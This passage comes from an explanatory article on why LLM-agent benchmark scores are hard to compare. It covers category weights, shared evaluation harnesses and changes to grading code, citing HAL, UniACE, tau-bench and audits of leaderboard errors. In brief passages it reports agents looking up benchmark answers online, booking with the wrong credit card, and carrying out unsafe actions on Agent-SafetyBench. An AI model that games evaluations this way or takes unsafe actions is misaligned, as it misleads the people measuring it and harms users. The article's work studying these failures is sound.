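| Agentic (mean of web search and memory) | 12.3 | 39.0 |
| Multi-turn | 35.4 | 45.4 |
| Live | 80.9 | 68.9 |
| Non-live | 90.2 | 37.4 |
| Hallucination | 77.2 | 81.7 |
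| **Overall with V4 weights** | **40.4** | **48.0** |
| Overall with five equal weights | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| Mean of non-live, live and multi-turn, as in V3 | 68.8 | 50.6 |

The larger model leads by 7.6 points with the V4 weights, trails by 4.7 if all five categories count equally, and trails by 18 under the V3 rule. Its non-live score of 37.4 is surprisingly low, since non-live requests are among the simplest in the benchmark. A problem with the format of its calls could be partly responsible. The low score is hard to see in the V4 total because the non-live category counts for only a tenth of it.

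Patil and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models excelled at single requests, while memory and long sequences of decisions remained difficult. V4 puts most of the weight on the difficult categories, which keeps the leading models' scores apart. But a developer who needs a small, cheap model to turn single requests into function calls would learn more from the live and non-live scores, and might well prefer Qwen3-8B.

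A model can also score well in a category for the wrong reason. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) found that some models that struggled even with simple requests, such as Minerva-7B, had almost perfect hallucination scores. A model that rarely calls functions can score well on hallucination because it makes few unwanted calls. With the V4 weights, a model that never called a function would get full marks for hallucination and an overall score of about 10 per cent. The best models in that comparison, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, led mainly because of the multi-turn tasks, on which EngGPT2 scored only 1 per cent.

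Any weakness in a category's grading affects the total score in proportion to the category's weight. Liu and Han criticised two multi-turn categories because the grader skips the turn in which the model should ask for missing information. Together, these categories make up 15 per cent of the V4 score.

Researchers don't always use the official formula. *Small agents should know what their tools do* leaves out web search and memory, and says that it therefore reports no official overall score. It gives an average of nine columns in one table and an average of four in others. In the nine-column average, multi-turn tasks count for 11 per cent instead of 30, and one column is a test that the official score excludes. Copying the average into a list of leaderboard scores would mix different measures under the same benchmark name.

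### Equal weights in the Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis gives its components equal weight. Version 2.1 of its Coding Agent Index, current since November 2026, is the average of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes real software projects | 132 | 0 if a blocking check fails, otherwise 70 to 100% |
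| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Works at a command line | 66 | Pass or fail |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Answers questions about how code works | 124 | Pass or fail |

Equal weights are easy to understand and don't depend on which models are in a pool, but choosing them also affects how much each task counts. Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, so each of its tasks counts twice as much. Solving one more Terminal-Bench task adds about half a point to an agent's score on the index, while solving one more FrontierCode task adds at most a quarter of a point.

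The three scores also have different units. FrontierCode's blocking checks cover problems that would stop a project's maintainers from accepting a change. An attempt that fails them scores zero, and one that passes scores between 70 and 100 per cent, depending on the remaining checks. An agent that passes the blocking checks in 60 per cent of its attempts can therefore score from 42 to 60, and could gain several points by improving details without producing more acceptable changes. On the other two benchmarks, a gain always means more passes. SWE-Atlas passes an answer only if it meets every criterion on its list.

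Equal weights also don't give the benchmarks equal influence on the ranking. If agents scored between 20 and 80 on one benchmark and between 55 and 65 on the other two, the first would mostly determine their order on the index. AgentBench's method of dividing by the average doesn't solve this either, because it adjusts the level of the scores in an environment but not the spread between models relative to that level.

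The index began in May 2026 and had gone through eight versions by November. Only the SWE-Atlas questions remain from the three original sets of tasks, and since July an answer to one has earned credit only if it meets all the criteria. In September, 66 harder command-line tasks replaced the previous 89. In October, FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE, another software benchmark, which had joined the index in June.

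Replacing tasks that agents can already solve keeps the index useful for comparing new agents. However, scores from August and November are then averages over different sets of tasks, even though both are called the Coding Agent Index and run from 0 to 100. Comparing agents fairly over time requires the older agents' results on the new version.

### When an overall score is enough

A ranking by overall score is most reliable when one agent leads in every component, because then no set of positive weights can reverse the order. In AgentBench, GPT-4 beat version 1.3 of Anthropic's Claude in all eight environments, so its higher overall score doesn't depend on the 2023 pool. GPT-4 also beat Claude 2 in seven environments and trailed by only 0.3 points in web shopping, so Claude 2 would rank higher only if web shopping had almost all the weight.

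*Agent-Reflex* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 73.2 to 62.9 on the Berkeley leaderboard. Claude is ahead in every category except hallucination, where it trails by 2 points. Its lead is only about 3 points larger than Qwen3-235B's lead over the other Qwen model, but it is much less sensitive to the weights.

If each agent leads in some components, the overall ranking depends on the weights, which may not match the work a user has in mind. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* page warns that two agents with similar index values can have different strengths. It also shows the score on each benchmark separately, so users can apply their own weights. A company that wants an agent to explain old code could look mainly at SWE-Atlas, and one that wants to automate its servers could look at Terminal-Bench.

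An average also lets strength in one area make up for complete failure in another, which τ-bench's rule for a single run does not allow. Claude 2 had the second-highest overall score in AgentBench, 2.49, but scored 0.0 on web browsing. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, came fifth overall but scored 26.0 on web browsing, so it would have been a better choice for that purpose in 2023.

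## What happens when different benchmarks are run with the same harness

Most agent benchmarks come with their own harness, so the same model gets different prompts, tool formats and step limits on each one. Several research groups have run many benchmarks through a single harness, hoping that the remaining differences in score would reflect the models and the tasks. Some scores rose or fell by more than 30 points, although the harness was not always the only thing that changed. A shared harness also suits some models better than others, and the benchmarks still use different metrics.

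### How a harness affects a score

*UniACE*, which presents one such shared harness, compares it with the Berkeley leaderboard's own harness on a web-search question. The agent has to find the headmistress, as of April 2025, of the high school attended by the coach of the team with the most Olympic titles in women's football. This requires identifying the US team, its coach Emma Hayes, and Hayes's school in London. The correct answer is Sarah Creasey.

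Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same search tools and the live web in both cases, and began with the same three searches. With the Berkeley harness, it then answered "I do not know", after three of its 20 permitted steps. With the UniACE harness, it kept searching and found the right name, in five steps in one version of the test and eight in another. The two harnesses differ in several ways:

| | Berkeley harness | UniACE harness |
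|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Three sentences on the format of the answer | About 120 lines, with a worked example of a search in several steps |
| Planning | No planning prompt | A separate prompt asks for known facts, missing facts and remaining steps |
| Memory | One growing list of messages | Separate records of tool calls, results and errors |
| After a failed action | No instruction to retry | A message to try again, with a new approach if necessary |
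| End of the run | Any reply without a tool call | Only a call to a special "final answer" tool |

The Berkeley instructions also allow "I do not know" as an answer, and the model used exactly those words. All these features changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Persistence helped here, but it could hurt on a task where the agent should give up.

Other harness effects come from the connection to the model. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several. (This is not the team behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.) OpenAI's interface rejects a type of tool parameter that Google's accepts, so a tool can work for one model and fail for another. Safety filters on Microsoft's cloud service can block a prompt that OpenAI's own service accepts. When a conversation outgrows the model's context, some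 harnesses delete the oldest messages, while others summarise them.

In the online shop example, a harness that deleted the customer's first message could have caused the wrong postcode, and the grader would still have counted the mistake against the agent. A step limit could also have changed the result. The agent made six calls, so a limit of five calls would have stopped it before the address change. If the agent was waiting until the end to tell the customer the refund amount and delivery date, it would have met one of the four goals instead of three.

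### One format for seven benchmarks

*UniACE* describes each benchmark as a triplet of instructions, tools and environments:

D = ⟨I, T, E⟩

The instructions contain the tasks and the grading information, which is hidden from the agent. The tools are Python functions described in a standard format. The environments are files, databases or small servers, and each task gets its own copy, so one run can't affect the next. A single harness handles the prompts, memory, tool calls and errors for every benchmark.

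The framework aims to keep each benchmark's own success rules. If a benchmark checks both the agent's answer and the final state of the environment, the task completion score is the two results multiplied together, as in τ-bench. If it checks only one, that result is the score.

The researchers converted AgentBench, the Berkeley leaderboard, τ-bench, τ²-bench, BrowseComp (difficult web-search questions), MultiAgentBench (tasks for groups of agents) and Agent-SafetyBench. They tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs, which used five billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). For each benchmark, they compared the results with previously published scores for two models.

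| Tasks | Model | Published score | UniACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| AgentBench, database | Llama-2-70B | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama-2-70B | 5.6 | 54.9 |
| τ-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 35.2 | 44.0 |
| τ-bench, airline | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.8 | 38.0 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
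| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, airline | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 40.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2 | 85.1 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9 | 69.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.6 points higher on AgentBench's database tasks with the UniACE harness. The researchers attribute most of the gain to fewer formatting errors, because UniACE uses structured tool calls where AgentBench made the model write its actions as text. This is plausible, since more than half of the database runs in the original AgentBench test ended with a formatting error. The same change could also affect AgentBench's overall ranking. Llama-2-70B beat Openchat-13b on the official score largely because it scored 21.3 on the card game, but it scored only 0.6 on that game with UniACE.

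The harness affected safety scores too. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of interactions judged safe fell from 31.2 to 21.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 37.3 to 22.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. Based on the runs, the researchers suggest that formatting errors had previously stopped the models from carrying out some unsafe actions. A harness that makes a model more capable can therefore lower its safety score.

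Agents with similar scores can also use very different amounts of computation. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B scored within two points of each other on web shopping, but Llama took five times as many steps and read about 15 times as many tokens.

### What changed besides the harness

Some of these differences have causes other than the harness. For web search, the researchers also replaced the live web with saved pages. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a published score of 22.5 per cent on the Berkeley leaderboard's web-search tasks. With the UniACE harness, it scored 24.5 per cent on the live web and 59.0 per cent on the saved pages, so nearly all of the gain came with the switch to saved pages. Some live sites had blocked the agent or changed their content. The saved pages were also easier to use. One saved record was 176 characters long, while a live page the agent fetched for the same task had about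 13,000 characters, many of them in menus.

The grading changed as well, despite the aim of keeping the native rules. The supplement to *UniACE* prints the instructions for its LLM judges, and several depart from the original rules:

- On τ-bench, the judge compares the conversation with a list of expected outcomes, whereas the original grader searches the agent's messages for particular strings.
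- On AgentBench's knowledge-graph questions, an agent gets credit only if it finds every answer. AgentBench uses F1, which gives partial credit.
- When a Berkeley task lacks a necessary detail, the judge gives credit for asking the user. The official checker skips that turn, as Liu and Han found.

The judging model, Gemini-3-Flash, agreed well with people on a sample of 300 runs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.95 between the judge and people, and 0.97 between two human annotators. But this test doesn't show whether the judge would have agreed with the original graders. Gemini-3-Flash was also one of the models under test.

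The cleanest evidence for a harness effect is therefore the web-search question, which was run with the same model, tools and live web, but it is only one question. On τ-bench and τ²-bench, UniACE changes the harness, the grading procedure and the implementation of the simulated customer, which it runs as a second agent. The resulting score changes show how much a score can depend on the whole setup, but not how many points come from the harness alone.

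### When the shared harness is the handicap

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7 per cent on τ-bench retail, ahead of GPT-4o and three much newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2 (41.7), Qwen3-235B (31.3) and Gemini-3-Flash (24.4). Of the models tested on these tasks, only GPT-5-mini did better, with 59.1. It seems more likely that something in the setup held the lower-scoring models back than that GPT-3.5-Turbo is better than they are.

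The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short tool calls that the harness could run directly, while GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed the calls or broke the format. If so, the scores partly reflected how well each model's output style suited the harness. But this explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o improved on the airline tasks and stayed ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo there.

The failure analysis also suggests that the harness suits some models poorly. A language model assigned one or more causes to each failed run across the benchmarks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 37.8 per cent of these labels were for output that the harness couldn't parse, and 24.5 per cent for reaching the step limit. Only 31.8 per cent were for poor reasoning, compared with 71.6 per cent for Qwen3-235B. A different format or step limit might have changed DeepSeek's results considerably, although following a format and finishing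 within a limit are useful skills.

The step limit is hard to interpret because *UniACE* allows each agent at most 20 steps but reports the combined steps of all the agents in a task. Several of its averages are therefore above 20. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the agent and the simulated customer can take up to 40 steps between them. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 52.8 on MultiAgentBench's research tasks, where a manager and five researchers work together.

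The rule doesn't explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's average of 27.0 on AgentBench's card game, which has only one agent. Perhaps the limit was different for this game, or the count includes retries. Either way, the reported figures don't show that every model had the same number of attempts, which a shared harness should control.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a Princeton leaderboard that standardises the evaluation harness. This is the software that starts the runs, records them, tracks their cost and passes the results to the grader. HAL accepts any agent that provides a simple Python function, so agents can keep their own harnesses and HAL can test the same model in more than one.

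HAL ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. HAL spread them over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. It found that four or more of these models had previously been tested with the same agent harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

The team also tried a generalist harness, with the same prompts and tools throughout, on three benchmarks. Harnesses designed for a particular benchmark were usually more accurate. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. The third benchmark, τ-bench airline, yielded no valid comparison because the specialised harness had real test tasks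 among the examples in its prompt, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs.

The best harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website navigation, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct. Using either harness as the standard would therefore favour one company's models. BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, although their accuracies were two percentage points apart. Because both the model and the harness differed, the gap in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

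Across four models, accuracy was the same or lower with the higher reasoning setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract overstates this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since the 21 cases include ties. For the Claude models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not hold for larger amounts.

Spending more on a model also did not reliably improve accuracy. The most expensive model to run was among the best choices for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 cost about five times as much as o4-mini but scored 30 per cent to o4-mini's 27 per cent.

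Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the run records for behaviour that the scores don't show. Some agents looked up the benchmark's answers online, and some used the wrong credit card to book a flight. In other cases the harness caused the failure. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the explanation was graded as a wrong answer. HAL's common software did not prevent every problem of this kind, and errors in its own grading and cost tracking later needed correction.

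Harbor is another piece of shared infrastructure. According to *UniACE*, it runs command-line agents in containers and can connect them to different benchmarks, but it doesn't give them a common agent harness. Two teams that use Harbor may therefore still test agents with different prompts, memory and retry rules.

### All the tools in one pool

A benchmark's harness usually offers only the tools its tasks require, which hints to the agent what to do. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) removes this hint. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, takes 496 tasks from seven existing datasets, including BrowseComp, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench, and offers the tools from all of them at once. An agent with a search question can also run code or call a customer-service tool, and the call will work even if it doesn't help with the task.

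The team ran ten models with each benchmark's usual tools and then with the full pool, three times each. All ten had lower averages with the pool, with relative drops of 7 to 31 per cent. On τ²-bench, for example, GPT-5 fell from 60.0 to 32.0 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 49.0 to 48.0.

Some agents did better on search tasks because they found tools that the usual setup didn't offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp, for example, rose from 16.2 to 23.1 per cent. In one case, an agent needed details about an AI model and used a tool that searches the website where developers publish such models. With ordinary web search, the agent had found the right model after six turns but few details about it.

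Li and colleagues also had the harness prompt agents to continue whenever they tried to stop, until the conversation reached a set length. Accuracy often rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and agents sometimes failed tasks at longer lengths that they had solved at shorter ones. A generous step limit is therefore not automatically fairer than a strict one, especially if the harness prompts agents to use all of it.

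Even with a common pool of tools, the choice of average affects which model leads. The study's text describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the strongest overall, but its table gives GPT-5 a higher average, 47.1 to Claude's 45.0. The table's figures fit an average that weights the four areas (search, coding, reasoning and tool use) equally, so the single reasoning dataset counts for a quarter of the total. A plain average of the seven datasets would put Claude ahead, 48.0 to 45.9.

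### Comparing models and comparing agents

The evidence that no harness suits every model raises the question of what a shared one can establish. Zhu and colleagues changed their own answer. The first version of their paper argued that a unified framework was "not optional, but necessary", because differences between harnesses obscure the ability of the underlying model. They wanted standard prompts, memory, tools and environments. The revised version, which has a new title, says that no single setup can serve every purpose, and distinguishes three kinds of evaluation:

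| Evaluation | What competes | What stays the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model comparison | Language models | The harness and other conditions | The model |
| Agent comparison | Complete agents | The tasks, grader, resources and other external rules | The model, prompts, memory and internal tools |
| Robustness test | One model or one agent | Whatever is under test | Stated conditions around it |

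Changing the prompt can test a language model's robustness, because the prompt is not part of the model. But a complete agent includes its prompt, so changing the prompt produces a different agent.

On this view, the UniACE runs compare models. They show that GPT-3.5-Turbo passed more τ-bench retail tasks than GPT-4o with the UniACE setup, but not that a shop should prefer GPT-3.5-Turbo, because a shop would choose a complete agent and could give each model the prompts and tools that suit it best. HAL's results can be used to compare several models within BrowserUse, or to compare combinations of model and harness across BrowserUse and SeeAct. General AgentBench is closest to a robustness test, because it keeps the model fixed and changes the tools around it.

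The three kinds of evaluation can each favor a different model without contradicting one another. One model may score highest in a common harness, another may power the best complete agent, and a third may lose the least performance when conditions change. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend ranking models and agents separately, with robustness results reported under each ranking, and oppose merging them into one score.

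A common harness could discourage innovation by denying researchers credit for better planning or memory. Zhu and colleagues answer that these improvements should count in the ranking of agents. Using a successful commercial agent as the common harness would not solve the fairness problem, because its developers may have designed it around one model. A common protocol for tools would not be enough either. General AgentBench uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, but developers using the protocol still choose their own prompts, memory and retries.

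The revised position is more convincing than the first because it accounts for how a shared harness can be useful without being neutral. Evaluators still have to choose a harness, though, and a ranking from one might not hold in another. Leading in several quite different harnesses is stronger evidence that a model is better.

### The same harness with different metrics

Even a perfectly neutral harness would not give the benchmarks a common unit. *UniACE* reports a "task completion score" between 0 and 100 for all its capability tests, but the number has several meanings:

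| Benchmark | What a score of 60 means |
|---|---|
| τ-bench | The agent passed 60 per cent of the tasks completely |
| AgentBench, web shopping | The purchases earned 60 per cent of the available credit for matching the requests |
| AgentBench, puzzles | On average, the agent earned 60 per cent of full credit, which it can get for the right solution or for some of the key facts |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | A judge's average rating was 3 out of 5 |

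The ratings on the bargaining tasks start at 1, and the conversion to a percentage divides them by 5, so the lowest possible score is 20 per cent. An agent that failed every task on τ-bench would get 0.

In the shop example, even if every benchmark ran the agent in the same harness and it made the same six calls each time, its result would still range from 0 under τ-bench's rule to a pass under AgencyBench's.

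## How changes in grading code make scores incomparable

Developers often change a benchmark's grading code after its release, while older scores stay on the leaderboard beside newer ones. Two scores on the same benchmark can therefore be based on different rules for success. Grading code can also contain errors that go unnoticed for months, because a wrong score looks like a correct one. In 2026, an audit of two carefully maintained leaderboards found errors large enough to change the agents' rankings.

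### One name, several success rules

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, scores its retail tasks differently in different releases. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, a paper on reducing the computation that agents need, set out the rules in two of them:

| Domain | Release 0.2.0 (October 2025) | Release 1.0.0 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail (114 tasks) | Final database and required strings | Final database and statements for an LLM judge to check (112 tasks), or final database only (2 tasks) |
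| Airline (50 tasks) | Final database and required strings | The same |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | Checks on the state of the environment (94 tasks), or these plus a check on actions (20 tasks) | The same |

Only 40 of the 112 retail tasks that use a judge contain statements for it to check. On the other 72, and on the two tasks without a judge, the result depends only on the final database. An agent might handle the online shop example correctly, including the postcode, but omit the delivery date from its reply. Under release 0.2.0, the agent fails if the date is a required string, whereas under release 1.0.0 it fails only if the task has a statement about the date and the judge detects the omission.

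*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study of LLM judges, found that the judged statements changed the result of 113 of 2,537 retail runs (4.5 per cent). These statements can only turn a pass into a fail, so scores based on the database alone would have been about 4.5 points higher on average. The full difference between the two releases could be larger or smaller, because the old rule also required certain strings.

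The airline rule stayed the same, so an agent that never replies can still pass a task in which it should refuse a request. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* page shows one such task. Its record includes the statement "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation", but that statement doesn't count towards the reward.

Release 1.0.0 also revised some retail and airline tasks without changing their task numbers, so matching two sets of results by task number can pair different tasks. Wang and colleagues label their results with the release and compare only scores from the same release.

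Benchmark names add to the confusion. The evaluation library EvalScope installs release 0.2.0 for τ²-bench and, according to its *tau2 bench* page, offers release 1.0.0 as a separate benchmark called τ³-bench. HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, publishes results for both the full and cleaned sets of τ-bench's airline tasks and uses the cleaned set for its main results, according to its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page.

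Separate implementations can still agree. Inspect Evals compares its own results for GPT-5 on τ²-bench with the official leaderboard's:

| Domain | Inspect Evals | Official leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 93.9% | 95.8% |

Each Inspect score differs from the leaderboard score by less than the Inspect score's standard error, although the two were run differently. Inspect ran each task once with no message limit, while the leaderboard used four runs and a limit of 100 messages. For the banking tasks, Inspect's default search tool differs from the official one, and Inspect Evals warns that those results are not directly comparable.

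### Runs that never reached the grader

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited HAL and τ²-bench's own leaderboard, using only the logs and saved runs that the two projects publish.

HAL tests models on τ-bench's airline tasks with Tool Calling, a harness specific to τ-bench, and with its own generalist harness. In December 2025 it removed the results of a third harness, which had test tasks in its prompt, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page. Liu compared the two remaining harnesses on nine models that HAL had run with both, using the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The generalist harness scored 13 points lower overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

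Most of this gap came from how conversations ended. τ-bench calculates the reward only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.

The generalist harness works through the task in its own loop, sends the simulated customer one closing message and exits. The grader runs only if the customer replies with the stop signal or the agent has already transferred the customer to a human. The customer usually doesn't send that signal. If the grader doesn't run, HAL's software stores a score of 0, even for an agent that gets everything right in the shop example.

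The grader ran on 98 per cent of the Tool Calling runs but only 51 per cent of the generalist runs. To grade the rest, Liu extracted the agent's tool calls from the logs, replayed them in the version of the environment that HAL specifies, and applied τ-bench's usual rule. The generalist harness's score rose from 30 to 43 per cent, which closed the gap with Tool Calling.

| Model | Tool Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all runs graded |
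|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The generalist harness still scores lower than Tool Calling for seven of the nine models, but for five of them the difference is now 3 points or less. With only 40 to 82 generalist runs per model, chance could explain differences that small. The harnesses also have different step limits and present the airline's policy differently. Tool Calling includes it in the prompt, while the generalist agent has to open a file to read it.

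Most of the newly passed runs were on tasks that require no change to the database. τ-bench passes such a run if the agent leaves the database unchanged, as the do-nothing agent did. On tasks that do require a change, the generalist harness's pass rate rose less, from 28 to 33 per cent. In all 23 newly passed runs on these tasks, Liu found the required change among the agent's own calls, so the agent had made the right change but originally received no credit.

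The replay method appears sound. Liu also tried it on generalist runs that HAL had already graded, and it reproduced the recorded result 84 per cent of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were runs that had originally passed but failed in the replay, so the corrected 43 per cent is more likely too low than too high.

### Doubled costs and the grader's own actions

HAL also counted the cost of some model calls twice. Its software logs a call once in a wrapper library and again in the model provider's client inside that library, and the cost calculation added both entries together. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct cost and 46 had the correct cost. For example, the *TAU-bench Airline* page listed a cost of $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 with its high reasoning setting on the 50 tasks, when the run had cost $74.99.

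The error makes cost comparisons unreliable because it depends on the harness and the provider instead of doubling every cost. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with one harness had correct costs, while most runs with the other two showed about twice the true amount.

This makes Kapoor and colleagues' cost comparisons from HAL less certain. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of harness and model appeared to cost about nine times as much as another. Even if the larger cost alone was doubled, the true ratio would be more than four. Their finding that the generalist harness was usually cheaper is harder to judge without knowing which costs were doubled.

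HAL's saved runs also contain tool calls that the agent never made. τ-bench's environment keeps a list of every action it executes. To calculate the reward, the grader resets the database and runs the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the solution's actions to the list. HAL then saves the list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68 per cent of 2,334 airline runs. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but its record showed the complete reference solution.

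Tool-call scores calculated from these records would be misleading. In the shop example, the record would contain the agent's six calls followed by the five reference calls, including the address change with the right postcode. Recall would rise from 80 to 100 per cent. F1 over all calls would fall from 72.7 to 62.5 per cent, because only five of the 11 calls would have a match. F1 over sets of calls, which ignores repeats, would rise from 80.0 to 90.9 per cent.

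When a generalist agent transfers a customer to a human, the grader runs before the harness sends its closing message. The reference calls therefore appear in the middle of the record, and cutting everything at the end doesn't remove them.

### Re-grading saved runs

Instead of rerunning old agents after changing a grader, developers can apply the new grader to saved runs. τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu re-graded public runs with four versions of the software and found three kinds of change:

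| Domain and release | Cause | Warning to users | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 1.0.1 | Corrections to the grading code | The release notes said that scores before and after were not comparable | Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline, 1.0.0 | New success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks | The release notes listed the changes but did not mention comparability | 77 of 800 runs changed result, and model scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
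| Telecom, 1.0.1 | The command misread four files | Warnings about individual calls, but no error | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking change was a legitimate correction. It turned no passing run into a failure in Liu's test, but it still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 agents on the leaderboard. The airline changes turned some passes into failures and some failures into passes, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. A leaderboard that mixed old airline results with re-graded ones would compare scores graded under different criteria.

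The telecom scores fell because of a bug in the re-grading command. Some τ²-bench runs use a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The command detects this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the tools the customer normally has. Every replayed call to those tools failed, but the command still calculated a score. One result dropped from 99 to 17 per cent. A file with the recognised name kept its original score, which points to the name check as the cause.

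Even without bugs, re-grading can't make every old run comparable. If a new release changes what a simulated customer asks for, the saved conversation still follows the old request, so the new grader would score the agent on a task it never received.

### How the maintainers responded

Liu reported the three problems to HAL's maintainers on 3 September 2026, and they replied on 7 October that they had reproduced all three. In leaderboard notes dated 5 October, the maintainers warned that some costs are too high by varying amounts and that the recorded actions may include the reference solution. They also described the generalist airline scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with the Tool Calling scores.

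As of 3 November, HAL's maintainers had not recalculated the costs or corrected the saved runs, and its code repository had been read-only since July. The τ-bench and τ²-bench developers had not replied to Liu's reports. An outside contributor had written a fix for the solo-mode bug, but the developers had not adopted it.

The audit covers only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are. Liu expects more errors elsewhere because other benchmarks also tie grading to the end of a conversation, log calls at several levels, and keep old scores after updating their graders. The inference is reasonable, but each case would still need checking.

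### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can account for a change in grading code only if the source of a score states which version of the grader was used. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The two reports used different harnesses, and an afternoon of reading was not enough to determine whether the scores were comparable.

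Moghadasi and Ghaderi then rated 12 papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for older, static tests such as MMLU. They used five fields, each with a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Field | Average, agent benchmarks | Average, static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
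| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **All applicable fields** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models or identified the exact software image of its environment. Some gave a label for the image, but developers can later attach the same label to a different image. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, partly because it counts failures by type. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, scored lowest, at 0.20 each.

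Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own ratings don't support their suggestion that the harness field, which does not apply to static tests, lowers the average for agent benchmarks. Without that field, the average would be 0.36.

A single auditor assigned all the ratings in one pass, and some were close calls. The auditor considered lowering AgentBench's rating for model settings from 1 to 0.5, which would reduce its overall score to 0.60 but hardly affect the group average. More seriously, the auditor rated two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, from their abstracts and software pages because the web versions of the papers failed to load. Leaving both out would raise the agent average to 0.40, still well below 0.66.

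The audit is a pilot covering 12 papers, and it doesn't include later papers that report new results on these benchmarks. It also measures disclosure, not accuracy, so HAL would have earned credit for publishing its costs even though many of them were wrong.

### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes several additions to leaderboards, most of which need only a few lines of code:

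| Addition | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| The share of runs that reached the grader | A generalist score of 30 per cent with only 51 per cent of runs graded |
| The ratio of total logged usage to usage without nested calls | A ratio of exactly 2 for 70 of HAL's runs |
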